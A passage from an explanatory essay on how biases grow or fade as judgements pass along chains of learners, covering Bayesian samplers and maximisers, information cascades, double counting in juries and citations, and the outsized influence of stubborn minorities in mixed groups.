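The 60 per cent prior affected this calculation only by breaking ties in favour of A. A prior of 51 or 80 per cent would have led to the same 85/15 split. Children choose A even after two -n endings only when the prior odds exceed 5.4 to 1, a prior of about 84.5 per cent. Above that threshold, the chain never leaves A.

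Griffiths and Kalish derive a formula for a similar case, in which speakers of two languages use the same word for some objects. Let *s* be the proportion of evidence that fits both languages equally well, and ε the chance that the remaining evidence points to the wrong language. Provided the prior is not strong enough to override clear evidence, the long-run share of the favoured language is

(*s* + (1 − *s*)ε) / (*s* + 2(1 − *s*)ε)

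The prior doesn't appear in the formula. In the village, *s* is the 42 per cent chance of hearing one -s and one -n, and ε is 0.155, which again gives 85 per cent. With *s* = 0 the formula gives one half, so the bias disappears if the evidence is never tied.

This happens in the village if each child hears an odd number of plurals. With three, the evidence always favours one dialect by at least 7 to 3, and prior odds of 1.5 to 1 cannot overturn that, so the chain spends half its time in each dialect. A prior of 75 per cent for A, or odds of 3 to 1, can overturn a majority of one, which raises A's share to 96 per cent. Changing the strength of a maximiser's bias therefore often has no effect, but it has a large effect when the bias crosses certain thresholds.

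### Less evidence, more exaggeration

With four plurals instead of two, ties are rarer and the share of A falls from 85 to 81 per cent. With ten plurals, it is 76 per cent. As the even number of observations grows, the prior determines the outcome less often. But even a very large number would leave the share at about 70 per cent, because wrong majorities become rare along with ties.

In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found a much larger effect when there were more languages to choose from. Each language in their model assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, such as verb types with different past-tense endings. Only four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, with all four meanings in the same class. The learners are maximisers with a mild preference for regularity, and think any one fully regular language 1.7 times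 as probable as any one fully irregular language. Five per cent of the examples they see contain errors.

Adding up the probabilities of the four fully regular languages gives:

| | Combined share of the fully regular languages |
| --- | --- |
| Learners' prior | 2.3% |
| Chain with 10 examples per generation | 58% |
| Chain with 6 examples | 70% |
| Chain with 3 examples | 84% |

An irregular form survives only if the next learner sees it, whereas a learner can reconstruct a regular form from examples of other meanings. Dowman and colleagues also tried a version in which some meanings came up more often than others, and irregular forms were most common for those meanings. Similarly, the ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses.

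*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) also reports from this work that a fairly strong preference for regularity leads to the same distribution of languages as one so weak that all languages start out almost equally probable. Some preference must exist, since otherwise nothing distinguishes regular languages from irregular ones, but its strength has no effect in this model.

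Samplers would have produced fully regular languages 2.3 per cent of the time, no matter how many examples they saw. Griffiths and Kalish compared the two kinds of learner in a similar model with 260 languages, four of which were compositional, meaning that each part of a word expressed part of the meaning. With samplers, the number of examples affected only the speed of the chain. When maximisers gave the compositional languages half of the prior probability and saw one or two examples at an error rate of 5 per cent, only compositional languages appeared. Other languages became possible with three examples and were more common with ten.

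### Learning from several people

Learners usually have more than one teacher. Griffiths and Kalish extended their result to infinitely large populations, but only if each learner still learns from one person. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, dropped that condition. Learners in his model are samplers who hear a few utterances, each from a randomly chosen speaker, and then adopt one of two languages. As before, 5 per cent of utterances are errors. If both languages start out equally common, the favoured one ends up with these shares of the population:

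| Learners' prior for the favoured language | 1 utterance | 2 utterances | 3 utterances | 5 utterances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

A learner who hears only one utterance has only one teacher, so the first column matches the prior. With three or more utterances, nearly everyone ends up speaking the same language, even if the prior barely favours it. More evidence therefore increases the exaggeration here, whereas it reduced it for maximisers with a single teacher.

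This happens because learners must choose one language, and they judge the utterances as if a single speaker had produced them all. Suppose a learner hears two utterances from one language and one from the other. With an error rate of 5 per cent, this evidence favours the language heard twice by 19 to 1. A learner with a 60/40 prior therefore adopts that language at least 93 per cent of the time, even though the two-to-one split might accurately reflect how many people speak each. A language with a lead gains a larger share of learners than its share of speakers, so its lead grows.

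This is the same S-shaped response that leads to lock-in among dot judges who trust votes too much. It makes the outcome depend on the starting point, so a large enough initial majority can override a bias that everyone shares. With a 60/40 prior and three utterances, the favoured language takes over if at least about 45 per cent of people speak it at the start. Below that, the other language takes over, and under Smith's formula the favoured one ends up with about 3 per cent of speakers.

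In a larger model with 27 languages, Smith found that some languages with high or middling prior probability ended up rarer than the least probable ones. This happens because the favoured languages compete, and the winner displaces the others. Ranking the learners' preferences by counting speakers would therefore give the wrong order.

Smith points out that the result may depend on how naive the learners are. People who realised that their evidence came from several speakers might not try to fit it to a single language. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* models such learners, who estimate how often people use each of two plural endings and then use the endings in those proportions.

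Suppose a learner's prior is equivalent to five imaginary plurals, three with -s and two with -n, and the learner then hears five plurals from random members of a large population. If a share *p* of the population's plurals end in -s, the learner hears 5*p* of them on average, and the average estimate of that share is (3 + 5*p*)/10. Starting from 20 per cent, the share of -s rises to 40, 50, 55 and 57.5 per cent in successive generations and settles at 60 per cent, the average of the prior. Having several teachers doesn't exaggerate a bias if learners can reproduce the mixture they hear.

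### Strong customs from weak biases

If a chain can turn a slight preference into a near-universal custom, a universal custom is poor evidence that individuals strongly prefer it. Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016), in *Culture Shapes the Evolution of Cognition*, ask what kind of bias natural selection would produce under these conditions. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, describes the simplest version of their model, which has two types of language. Each learner has a fixed number of genes, for example 100, and their prior is the proportion that favour the first type. Learners are maximisers, and those who share a language with more of the population have more children.

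If slightly more than half of the genes favour one language, nearly everyone ends up speaking it, because the chain exaggerates the difference. While both languages are still in use, genes that favour the more common one help learners whose evidence is ambiguous, so selection spreads them. Once almost everyone speaks the same language, the evidence is rarely ambiguous, so a learner with a weak bias does as well as one with a strong bias. Selection can then no longer strengthen the bias.

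Kirby reports that the model's population ends up with one language and a very weak bias towards it, whether the first learners have no preference or can learn only one type of language. This happens because random mutations weaken a strong bias that no longer brings any advantage. Strong biases evolve only when the modellers switch off cultural transmission, so that genes alone determine which language a person speaks.

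Thompson and colleagues conclude that we should assume by default that weak biases, not strong innate constraints, underlie any behaviour people pass on through culture. Kirby reports that they found the same pattern in many variations of the model. But Smith notes that the pattern depends on culture preventing selection from acting on the strength of a bias. In models where a stronger bias directly makes a person learn faster or more accurately, selection can still favour it.

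### Do people sample or maximise?

The choice between these two ways of answering determines whether a chain with one teacher reproduces its members' prior or exaggerates it, and the evidence about which one people use is inconclusive. Griffiths and Kalish give some reasons to expect sampling. In many learning experiments, people choose options roughly in proportion to their probability, and psychologists' models of categorisation commonly assume that they do. Griffiths and Kalish add, however, that researchers had not studied the question in much depth for language.

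The proportions in a group's answers don't show how its members decide. If 60 per cent of a group choose A, each person may be sampling from the same 60/40 belief, or everyone may be maximising with slightly different beliefs. Judges in the dot experiment could have always chosen the colour they thought more likely and still looked like samplers, because each got a slightly different impression of the dots.

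There is also an evolutionary argument for maximising. Smith and Kirby, in *Natural Selection for Communication Favours the Cultural Evolution of Linguistic Structure*, extended both kinds of model to include biological evolution, and found that selection for communication favours the conditions under which culture most influences the structure of language. This makes sense because a maximiser is more likely than a sampler to end up speaking the same language as the teacher. But the argument concerns what would have been useful for learning a language, so it is little evidence of how people judge dots or do anything else where agreeing with others brings no reward.

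People may also do something between sampling and maximising, such as squaring the odds before they sample. Someone who believes A at odds of 3 to 2 would then choose it at odds of 9 to 4. The table compares such people with pure samplers and maximisers in the village, using a 60/40 prior and two plurals per child. In the middle column, the children learn from adults who are equally likely to speak either dialect.

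| How learners choose | Choose A alone, having heard nothing | Choose A alone, after two plurals from evenly mixed adults | Share of A in the long run of a chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| Squaring the odds, then sampling | 69% | 60% | 65% |
| Maximising | 100% | 71% | 85% |

Whether the chain amplifies the bias depends on which solo learners it is compared with. A maximiser who has heard nothing always chooses A, so a chain of maximisers is less biased than its members would be if they had heard nothing, even though it exaggerates their 60 per cent belief. All three chains are more biased than solo learners who have seen balanced evidence, but for samplers the difference is only three points. The solo judges in the dot experiment resemble this second group, since they saw displays in which each colour was in the majority equally often.

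An experimenter could tell samplers from maximisers by changing how much evidence passes between generations. In the village, samplers would settle at 60 per cent for A whether they heard two plurals or three, while maximisers would settle at 85 per cent with two and 50 per cent with three. Nine generations would be enough, as in the experiment with bars, because by then less than 1 per cent of the seed's influence would remain in any of these chains. The participants would have to share the 60/40 prior and understand that each plural is 70 per cent reliable, which is easier to arrange with an artificial task than with a real language.

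## Counting the same evidence twice

Even samplers can become more biased if they are wrong about where the previous person's answer came from. This happens when they double count, which means treating another person's judgement as new evidence when it rests on evidence, or a bias, that they already have.

### A jury that reads the last vote

In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues imagine twelve jurors who take a straw poll before they deliberate. Each juror writes a vote for the plaintiff or the defendant on a notepad, tears off the sheet and passes the pad on. The paper is so thin that the next juror can read the vote from the dents it left. Having watched the same trial, each juror thinks it 60 per cent likely that the plaintiff should win. Each also treats the previous vote as 90 per cent likely to be right.

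A belief of 60 per cent is odds of 3 to 2. Trust of 90 per cent means that a vote for the plaintiff multiplies these odds by nine and a vote for the defendant divides them by nine. After a plaintiff vote, the next juror therefore has odds of 13.5 to 1 and votes for the plaintiff 93.1 per cent of the time. After a defendant vote, the odds are 1 to 6 and the figure is 14.3 per cent. The chance of switching to the defendant is 0.069, the chance of switching to the plaintiff is 0.143, and the rule for two-state chains gives a long-run share of

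0.143 / (0.143 + 0.069) = 67 per cent

The first juror votes for the plaintiff 60 per cent of the time, and the twelfth is already close to 67 per cent.

No new evidence entered the chain after the trial. The previous juror's vote came from the same testimony that the current juror has already weighed, so the current juror should give it no weight. Jurors who understood this would ignore the dents left in the paper by the previous vote and vote for the plaintiff 60 per cent of the time, no matter how long the chain was.

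The poll as a whole is far more misleading than the seven extra points in its average suggest. Twelve jurors voting separately would be unanimous for the plaintiff in about one poll in 460. When they vote in the chain, 27 per cent of polls are unanimous for the plaintiff and another 7 per cent for the defendant. Someone who collected twelve identical sheets would naturally think the case was clear, although every juror had left the courtroom in some doubt.

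### How far a single vote can carry a bias

More trust makes the bias worse, but only up to a point. Write *o* for the odds that each juror brings from the trial and *T* for the factor by which a vote changes them, which was nine above. The switching chances are

to the plaintiff: *o*/(*o* + *T*)

to the defendant: 1/(1 + *oT*)

Dividing the first by the second gives the long-run odds on a plaintiff vote:

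*o* · (1 + *oT*)/(*o* + *T*)

With *T* = 1, jurors ignore each other and the odds stay at *o*. As *T* grows, the fraction approaches *o*, so the long-run odds approach *o*². Observing one vote can therefore at most square the odds. For example, odds of 3 to 2 (60 per cent) can rise to at most 9 to 4 (69 per cent).

The lean toward the plaintiff counts twice because it makes jurors more reluctant to abandon a run of plaintiff votes and quicker to abandon a run of defendant votes. It can't count a third or fourth time, even though someone also influenced the previous juror, because a vote alone doesn't show how sure the voter was.

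| Trust in the previous vote | Twelfth juror votes for the plaintiff | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 65% | 65% |
| 90% | 67% | 67% |
| 99% | 62% | 69% |

In the last row, jurors trust the previous vote almost completely and rarely depart from it. The chain therefore needs well over a hundred jurors to get near its limit, and twelve jurors mostly repeat the first juror's vote.

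Seeing a tally of votes amplifies bias more than seeing a single vote. When each wave sees *n* votes, the long-run formula for the dot experiment gives limiting odds of *o* to the power 2*n*, which is 657 to 1 for waves of eight and odds of 3 to 2. Real people are much more cautious. Participants in the dot experiment effectively trusted each previous vote at 53 per cent, and such low trust mattered only because they saw eight votes at a time. If the jurors trusted the single previous vote that little, the chain would settle at 60.6 per cent, a shift too small for an experimenter to notice.

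### What a biased vote is worth

The jurors should have ignored each other because they had all seen the same evidence. In the dot experiment, each person had a separate one-second look at the display, so their votes contained new information mixed with a bias they shared. Ignoring the votes would waste that information, but people who took them at face value would add the shared bias to their judgments again.

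Suppose that everyone shares a bias of β = 0.27 towards green, and that looking at the dots adds 0.4 in log-odds for whichever colour is in the majority. These values are close to those in the dot experiment. If green is correct, a solo judge's log-odds of saying green are 0.27 + 0.4 = 0.67, or a probability of 66.2 per cent. If blue is correct, they are 0.27 − 0.4 = −0.13, or a probability of 46.8 per cent.

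The value of a vote depends on how much likelier it is under one answer than under the other:

a green vote: ln(0.662/0.468) = 0.35 towards green

a blue vote: ln(0.532/0.338) = 0.45 towards blue

A green vote is worth less because people often say green anyway. The bias makes the two values unequal but doesn't change their sum, which is 0.8, twice the private evidence.

A reader who doesn't know about the bias would notice that solo judges are right about 60 per cent of the time and give every vote the same weight, 0.39 in log-odds. Each vote's weight is only slightly wrong, but the error builds up over eight votes. For example, this naive reader treats a four-four tie as no evidence either way, while a correct reader treats it as evidence for blue, at about 60 to 40, because a biased group would normally have produced more green votes. The table shows how far eight solo votes move each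 reader towards green on average, in log-odds.

| | Green is correct | Blue is correct | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive reader | +1.02 | −0.20 | +0.41 |
| Correct reader | +0.61 | −0.63 | −0.01 |

The votes help the correct reader about equally whichever colour is right, and on average they add nothing to that reader's own lean. They help the naive reader a great deal when green is right and very little when blue is right. Overall, they push the naive reader a further 0.41 towards green, which is more than the bias that produced the push.

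To make the correction, a reader must know roughly how biased the voters are. Readers don't strictly have to know about their own bias, since someone who sees too much green could still discount other people's green votes. But when the bias is shared, people who don't recognize it in themselves have no reason to suspect it in others. The others' votes match what they saw, so the voters look reliable and the tally seems to confirm their own biased impression.

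Experience would not help quickly either. A participant in the dot experiment who saw a tally for each of eight displays saw 64 votes. With the figures above, about 36 of these would favour the shared colour, compared with 32 in an even split, and chance often produces a gap of that size. In later waves, the votes are also no longer independent. The eight people in wave 2 all read the same tally from wave 1, so to interpret their votes correctly, a participant in wave 3 would have to work out how much of their agreement came from that tally.

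### Rational cascades and naive herds

People can arrive at a shared error by copying each other, even if nobody counts the same evidence twice. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described how this can happen to rational people who choose one after another. Economists call the result an information cascade.

*Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning* (Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum, 2018) uses a game that shows how a cascade starts. One urn has five red balls for every blue one, and the other has five blue balls for every red one. An experimenter secretly fills a bag from one of the urns. Each person in turn looks at one ball from the bag, keeps its colour private, and announces which urn they think the bag was filled from. Each red ball multiplies the odds that it was the mostly red urn by five.

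If the first two people say red, both have presumably seen red balls, and the odds are 25 to 1 for red. A third person who sees a blue ball still has odds of 5 to 1 for red and should say red. So should everyone after that, whatever ball they see. Announcements from the third person on therefore add no information, and rational observers stay at 25 to 1 even if a hundred more people say red. If two matching announcements start a cascade, it is wrong one time in 26, which matches the observers' confidence.

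In papers published in 2010 and 2014, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin modelled people who imitate others without noticing that the others were imitating too. In the urn game, such people make the same announcements as rational people and are wrong just as often, but they treat every announcement of "red" as a report of another red ball. After ten such announcements, they put the odds in favour of red at nearly ten million to one, although they are still wrong one time in 26.

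This difference in confidence matters when better evidence arrives. Suppose a newcomer shows everyone three blue balls. A rational group changes its mind, because three blue balls outweigh the two red ones that started the cascade. The naive group sticks with red because it thinks it has seen ten red balls.

The two theories also differ on what happens when people can state exactly how sure they are. A precise statement reveals the speaker's evidence, so rational people no longer get stuck in a cascade and the group learns everything its members know. Naive people may do worse, because early opinions enter every later one and carry far too much weight, so a population can end up fully confident of the wrong answer. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) explain in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* that rational cascades leave a group less certain than its combined evidence warrants, while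 neglect of redundancy leaves it more certain.

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, people would often have to move away from an opinion because others expressed it, which feels perverse. Eyster and colleagues give the example of financial analysts who read each other's reports every day. If yesterday's reports were all excellent, today's analysts start from that, so a merely good report today means its writer has learned something bad.

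### Small errors about other people

The naive herd makes a large mistake, but Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) prove in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* that a small mistake can also do substantial damage. In their model, a large population tries to learn some quantity, such as the quality of a product. Everyone gets one private clue at the start. In each later round, everyone meets a random person and sees what that person chose. Choices depend on taste as well as belief, so people need to know how tastes vary to interpret the choices they see.

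If people have exactly the correct view of other people's tastes, everyone eventually learns the true value of the quantity. But for any false value, there is a mistaken view of those tastes, as close to the correct one as you like, that makes everyone certain of that false value, whatever the true one is. A person learning alone from the world is much safer, because slightly misunderstanding the evidence leads only to a slightly wrong conclusion.

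If people judge a curry house by how many of their neighbours eat there, but slightly underestimate how many of those neighbours like spicy food, they will see more customers than they expected and think better of the cooking. Their higher opinion brings in more customers, again slightly more than they now expect, so their opinion rises again. Each person's own first meal might have restrained this, but it is now one observation among hundreds. Opinions can stop changing only when the expected crowd matches the actual one, which depends on people's tastes and beliefs but not on the quality of the food.

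When nobody allows for a shared bias, people also misunderstand why others choose as they do, but the theorem doesn't mean that every such error is ruinous. Frick and colleagues show that with most misperceptions, beliefs still follow the truth crudely, jumping between a few fixed values. If the number of possible answers is finite, errors below a certain size do no lasting harm. That size shrinks as the number of answers grows, so a choice between two colours is about as safe as a problem can be. The extreme result also requires private clues to become insignificant, whereas everyone in the dot experiment got a new look at the dots.

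### Do people notice a shared source?

Eyster and colleagues tested for double counting with a task that needs only addition. They gave each of 168 students at University College London a private number, the difference between heads and tails in 100 simulated coin flips. The students took turns estimating the sum of their own number and the numbers of everyone who had gone before them. They could see all the earlier estimates. Each student could earn up to £24, less 25p for each unit of error.

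In half the sessions, students moved one at a time. The previous estimate should already include all the earlier numbers, so a student should add their own number to it and ignore the other estimates. Three-quarters of them did this. They earned £18.25 on average and would have earned £16.99 by entering only their own numbers. Most of those who missed the target erred in the direction that double counting would produce, but the harm was mild in games this short. Eyster and colleagues simulated a game twice as long with a similar mix of players, in which the last player would have done better by ignoring everyone else.

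In the other sessions, students moved four at a time. Students in the second group should add the first group's four estimates to their own number. Each of the second group's four estimates then already includes the first group's total, so a student in the third group who adds them up counts that total four times and must subtract it three times. About 35 per cent of third-group entries made this correction. Many others added up everything on the screen.

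The first group's numbers should have had a weight of one in every later estimate, but their actual weight was 1.0 in the second group, 3.0 in the third, 13.5 in the fifth and 19.6 in the sixth. In one game the numbers up to the last round added up to −12, but the last four students entered −34, −1,654, −2,046 and −1,732. The entry of −2,046 would have been correct if everyone else had also done the sums perfectly. Students in these sessions earned an average of £14.93, less than the £18.32 they would have earned by ignoring other people's estimates and entering their own numbers.

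The dot experiment also used waves, but its participants saw only the latest tally. Even someone who understood the risk of counting the same evidence twice would have had no earlier tally to subtract.

Whalen and colleagues found that people were more alert to shared sources. In their first experiment, 123 people recruited online read that three friends had all named the red urn, then saw a blue ball themselves. Some read that the friends each had their own ball and sat in separate rooms. Others read that the friends each had their own ball but sat at one table and heard each other's answers. The rest read that the friends had all looked at the same ball. If friends always name the more likely urn, Bayes' rule gives the red urn a probability of 96 per cent in the first case, 83 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third.

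Participants rated the two urns on an eleven-point scale. They sided with the friends 0.8 standard deviations less when the friends had shared a ball than when they had been in separate rooms. Whether the friends had heard each other's answers made no clear difference. This could mean people overlook influence between speakers, but the gap between 96 and 83 per cent is small enough that a modest experiment could miss it.

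Whalen and colleagues therefore designed a case with a larger gap. They added to each urn one special ball that identified the urn with certainty, and had the third friend disagree with the other two. At a shared table, someone who hears two people say red and still says blue has probably seen the special ball. In separate rooms, the same answer could easily come from an ordinary blue ball. The 124 participants followed the majority 0.65 standard deviations less at the shared table. People can evidently take account of who heard whom, at least when a dissenter draws attention to it.

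Their remaining experiment, with about 400 people, suggests a limit to this. In one condition, the friends whispered the colours of their balls along the line and only the last one spoke aloud. According to the model, her announcement reflected as much evidence as those of three friends at a table who each announced an urn, but participants were more willing to side with the three friends than with her.

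Averages like these can also hide how few people make the correction. In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024), people decided over ten rounds whether they were on a planet with mostly red fish or one with mostly blue. Each person caught one red fish and saw the running judgements of two simulated players. Some learned that the second player could see the first one's answers. Allowing for this made red the better answer, and this group's judgements, averaged over the ten rounds, shifted towards red, but only 34 per cent of the group chose red at the end. Across all 146 participants, a naive model that took every judgement at face value was the best fit for 48 per cent, and a model that corrected for the shared source was the best fit for 24 per cent. With real people in all three roles, the figures were 62 and 10 per cent, though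 from only 21 people.

*Treasure Hunt*, however, reports a field experiment in which college students passed clues to each other in ordinary conversation. The results fit better with the assumption that people remember where a clue came from and avoid counting it twice than with the assumption that they don't. But the clues travelled no more than two steps, so students had little to keep track of. It is much harder to remember where a summary such as "7 of 8 chose green" came from.

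### Trusting other people too little

A large body of evidence also suggests that people pay too little attention to others' choices. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments in which people chose in turn after seeing a private clue and some earlier choices. On average, people went against their own clue only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, though they should have done so once the odds passed 1 to 1. When following others would have paid better, most people didn't do it.

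Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, attribute part of this to a fault in the method. Weizsäcker had estimated the quality of the private clues from the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true quality. Using the true values and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions, they found that people abandoned their clue once it was 61 per cent likely to be wrong, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. Participants followed others in 60 per cent of the cases where they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44 per cent, and relied on their own clue in 92 per cent of the cases where they should have. People were therefore still biased towards their own clue, but less than Weizsäcker had estimated.

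People can give votes too little weight and still double count them, because double counting means failing to reduce a vote's weight when it shares a source with other votes. Participants in the dot experiment gave the votes too little weight, but their shared bias still grew because the weight they did give applied to the bias in the votes as well as the evidence.

### A claim that grew by citation

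Scientists rarely repeat the experiments they rely on. They cite earlier papers, which may in turn cite others. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one medical claim through every English-language paper that discussed it in PubMed's records, the main index of biomedical research. The claim is that the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, abnormally contain beta-amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, or the molecules it comes from. Greenberg found 242 papers and 675 citations.

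The most influential evidence for the claim came from four papers by one laboratory, two of which probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers contained results that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients. Of these patients, 28 had no affected fibres and the other seven had at most five each, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the citations to all ten.

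Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains of references that lead from one paper through others to an earlier one. Between 1996 and 2007 the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. Four review articles by a single research group, which contained no new data on the claim, lay on 95 per cent of all paths. Readers who took each new paper as further support would have been counting the same few experiments over and over. (The number of paths overstates the repetition, because one citation to a much-connected review adds all of that review's paths at once.)

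Some claims were also stated with more certainty as they spread. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated without qualification that the deposits come before other damage. Some version of this claim about timing appeared in 27 papers, and a quarter of the citations they gave for it were to papers that did not discuss timing. Greenberg found similar distortions in successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health.

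Besides counting the same evidence twice, authors left out contrary evidence. To find out how much this omission mattered, Greenberg simulated a version of the network in which every paper that supported the claim also acknowledged equivalent critical findings available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers ranked among the authorities on the question.

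## Mixed groups and unequal influence

In most of the models so far, everyone in a chain has the same bias. In a real jury or electorate, people have different biases, and some are much harder to persuade than others. Navarro and colleagues simulated several such mixed chains and found that they can settle well away from the average of their members' biases, closer to the members who change their minds least.

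### Why stubborn learners have more influence

One simulation concerns a grammatical rule in an invented language. A learner hears ten sentences, estimates how often speakers follow the rule, and produces ten sentences for the next learner. Half of the learners have a weak bias towards the rule, as if they had already heard three sentences, two of which followed it. The other half have a strong bias against it, as if they had already heard eleven, only one of which followed it. A chain of only the first kind of learner settles at 67 per cent rule-following sentences, and a chain of only the second kind at 9 per cent. The mixed chain settles at 27 per cent, below the 38 per cent average of the two.

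When the share of rule-following sentences is 27 per cent, a learner hears on average 2.67 of them out of ten. A weakly biased learner then produces them at a rate of (2 + 2.67)/(3 + 10), or 36 per cent, and a strongly biased learner at a rate of (1 + 2.67)/(11 + 10), or 17.5 per cent. These rates are about nine points above and below the original share, so the average stays the same. At 38 per cent, the average would fall, because weakly biased learners would raise the share by 7 points and strongly biased learners would lower it by 15.

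In general, a learner whose prior is worth *c* imaginary sentences, and who hears *n* real ones, gives that prior a weight of

*c*/(*c* + *n*)

The chain's long-run average is a weighted average of the learners' priors, with a weight of 0.23 for each weakly biased learner and 0.52 for each strongly biased one, so a strongly biased learner counts 2.3 times as much. The weakly biased learners end up more than 30 points from their own prior, while the strongly biased learners end up less than 10 points from theirs.

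A small minority can have a large effect if everyone else is easily influenced. Navarro and colleagues modelled a population in which 95 per cent of learners had no bias. These learners had a prior equivalent to having seen two sentences, one that followed the rule and one that didn't. The other 5 per cent had a prior equivalent to 101 sentences, of which 100 followed the rule. On average, the learners' priors gave the rule a probability of 52 per cent, but the population ended up following it almost 80 per cent of the time.

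The influence of such a minority depends on how much each learner hears. The weighted average is 61 per cent if learners hear ten sentences each and 78 per cent if they hear a hundred. With a hundred sentences, an unbiased learner copies the previous speaker almost exactly, and so does little to undo an extreme learner's effect. Hearing more therefore shifts the outcome towards the extreme learners in a mixed chain of samplers, but not in a chain with a shared prior.

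The effect is greater still if learners maximise. An unbiased maximiser chooses the most probable rate of rule-following, which is exactly the rate they have just heard. Unbiased learners therefore do not systematically shift the rate, and only the extreme 5 per cent do. By the hundredth learner, almost everyone in the simulation followed the rule all the time.

### The mixed jury

The jurors who read each other's votes from the dents in a notepad thought the plaintiff 60 per cent likely to deserve to win, and trusted the previous vote so much that their chain settled at 67 per cent. Navarro and colleagues also simulated a jury in which half the members were of this kind and half were independent jurors, who ignored the dents and voted for the plaintiff 40 per cent of the time. The mixed jury settled at 43 per cent, below both the average of the two priors (50 per cent) and the average of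 what the two kinds of juror would do in separate chains (54 per cent).

We can reproduce this figure by seating the two kinds alternately. A trusting juror votes for the plaintiff 93.1 per cent of the time after a plaintiff vote and 14.3 per cent of the time after a defendant vote. Sitting next to an independent juror, the trusting juror therefore votes for the plaintiff with probability

0.4 × 0.931 + 0.6 × 0.143 = 0.458

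The average of 40 and 45.8 per cent is about 43 per cent. The independent jurors have not changed their position, but the trusting ones have switched sides.

Navarro and colleagues called their paper *When extremists win*, but the independent jurors are not extreme. Their 40 per cent is as far from an even split as the trusting jurors' 60 per cent. They have more influence only because they don't listen. They happen to be right not to, but they would have just as much influence if they were ignoring something important.

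Navarro and colleagues suggest that this gives people a motive to express confidence and may partly explain why overconfidence is so common. The simulations support only part of this idea. In these chains, confidence increases a person's influence only by making them less responsive to others, because nobody can see how sure the previous person was. Someone who spoke confidently but privately gave way to every new opinion would gain no influence.

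### When the average stays where it was

When a population is divided into two groups, one group can easily be more stubborn than the other. Navarro and colleagues also simulated populations in which everyone had a slightly different leaning and passed on a numerical judgement. In some populations the leanings were spread evenly around zero, while in others they still averaged zero but had a long tail on one side. Within each type, belief strength was either the same for everyone, greatest among people with extreme leanings, or greatest among those near the centre.

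The average shifted substantially in only one of the six combinations, the one with a lopsided population whose extreme members were also the most confident. If leanings are evenly spread, confident people at one end offset equally confident people at the other. If extreme people are no more confident than anyone else, they have no extra influence. So a group's average can shift substantially when people who lean in a particular direction are also more confident, but variety of opinion alone does not have this effect.

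This probably explains why an earlier model gave a more reassuring result. In *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009) simulated generations of learners with different priors, who all learned from the pooled output of the previous generation. When the learners were samplers, the mixed population settled at the simple average of what each kind would have produced in a population of its own. Navarro and colleagues point out that the priors in that model happened to be equally strong. Even with equally strong priors, maximisers did not settle at a simple average.

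Mixing also made people more alike in all six of Navarro and colleagues' combinations, including those where it left the average unchanged. Anyone who saw only the chain's output would underestimate how much its members disagreed. This is a problem for experiments that use chains to discover people's priors, because the output may not match anyone's prior.

It is also hard to guess which biases a mixture will distort. In another simulation, learners sorted eight items on a line into two categories. They differed in how widely they generalised from examples, which affected how strongly they preferred to group neighbouring items and to make categories of unequal size. In a mixed chain, the average preference for grouping neighbours barely changed. But the learners' differences over category size almost vanished, because those with little preference about size preserved whatever imbalance they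 received.

### Australians and Americans

To test the idea with people, Navarro and colleagues asked participants before Australia's 2016 election who would be prime minister afterwards. The options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the two main parties, and two retired prime ministers, John Howard of Australia and Gordon Brown of Britain. Some participants divided 100 per cent among the four names. Australian students gave Turnbull 47 per cent and Shorten 35 per cent. American online workers divided it almost evenly, giving each name between 21 and 29 per cent.

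Another 320 people first read a recommendation from an imaginary friend, who followed Australian politics closely but had been drinking. The software picked the name at random. Sixty per cent of the Americans chose the recommended name, whereas the Australians tended to choose Turnbull whatever the friend recommended.

The researchers then assembled chains from these separate answers. If one person's answer was "Turnbull", the next link was a randomly chosen participant whose friend had recommended Turnbull, and so on. This let them vary the proportion of Australians without recruiting anyone new. In an all-American chain, the most common answer was Brown, at 42 per cent. Once 10 to 20 per cent of the links were Australian, the most common answer was Turnbull. When 90 per cent were Australian, the Americans chose Turnbull 47 per cent of the time and Brown 24 per cent. The Australians' answers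 changed much less as the mixture changed.

Assembling chains in this way is legitimate if people respond only to the advice in front of them. But the participants thought the advice came from a knowledgeable friend, and they might have given less weight to a random stranger's guess. The all-American chain chose Brown far more often than the 23 per cent that Americans gave him when asked directly. That chain did not return to the average prior, so mixing cannot be the only source of distortion.

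Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that deferring was sensible here. The Americans knew little about Australian politics, and the influence of a few Australians made their answers look much better informed. The people hardest to influence also knew the most, which is good for a group.

### Partisan groups that became more accurate

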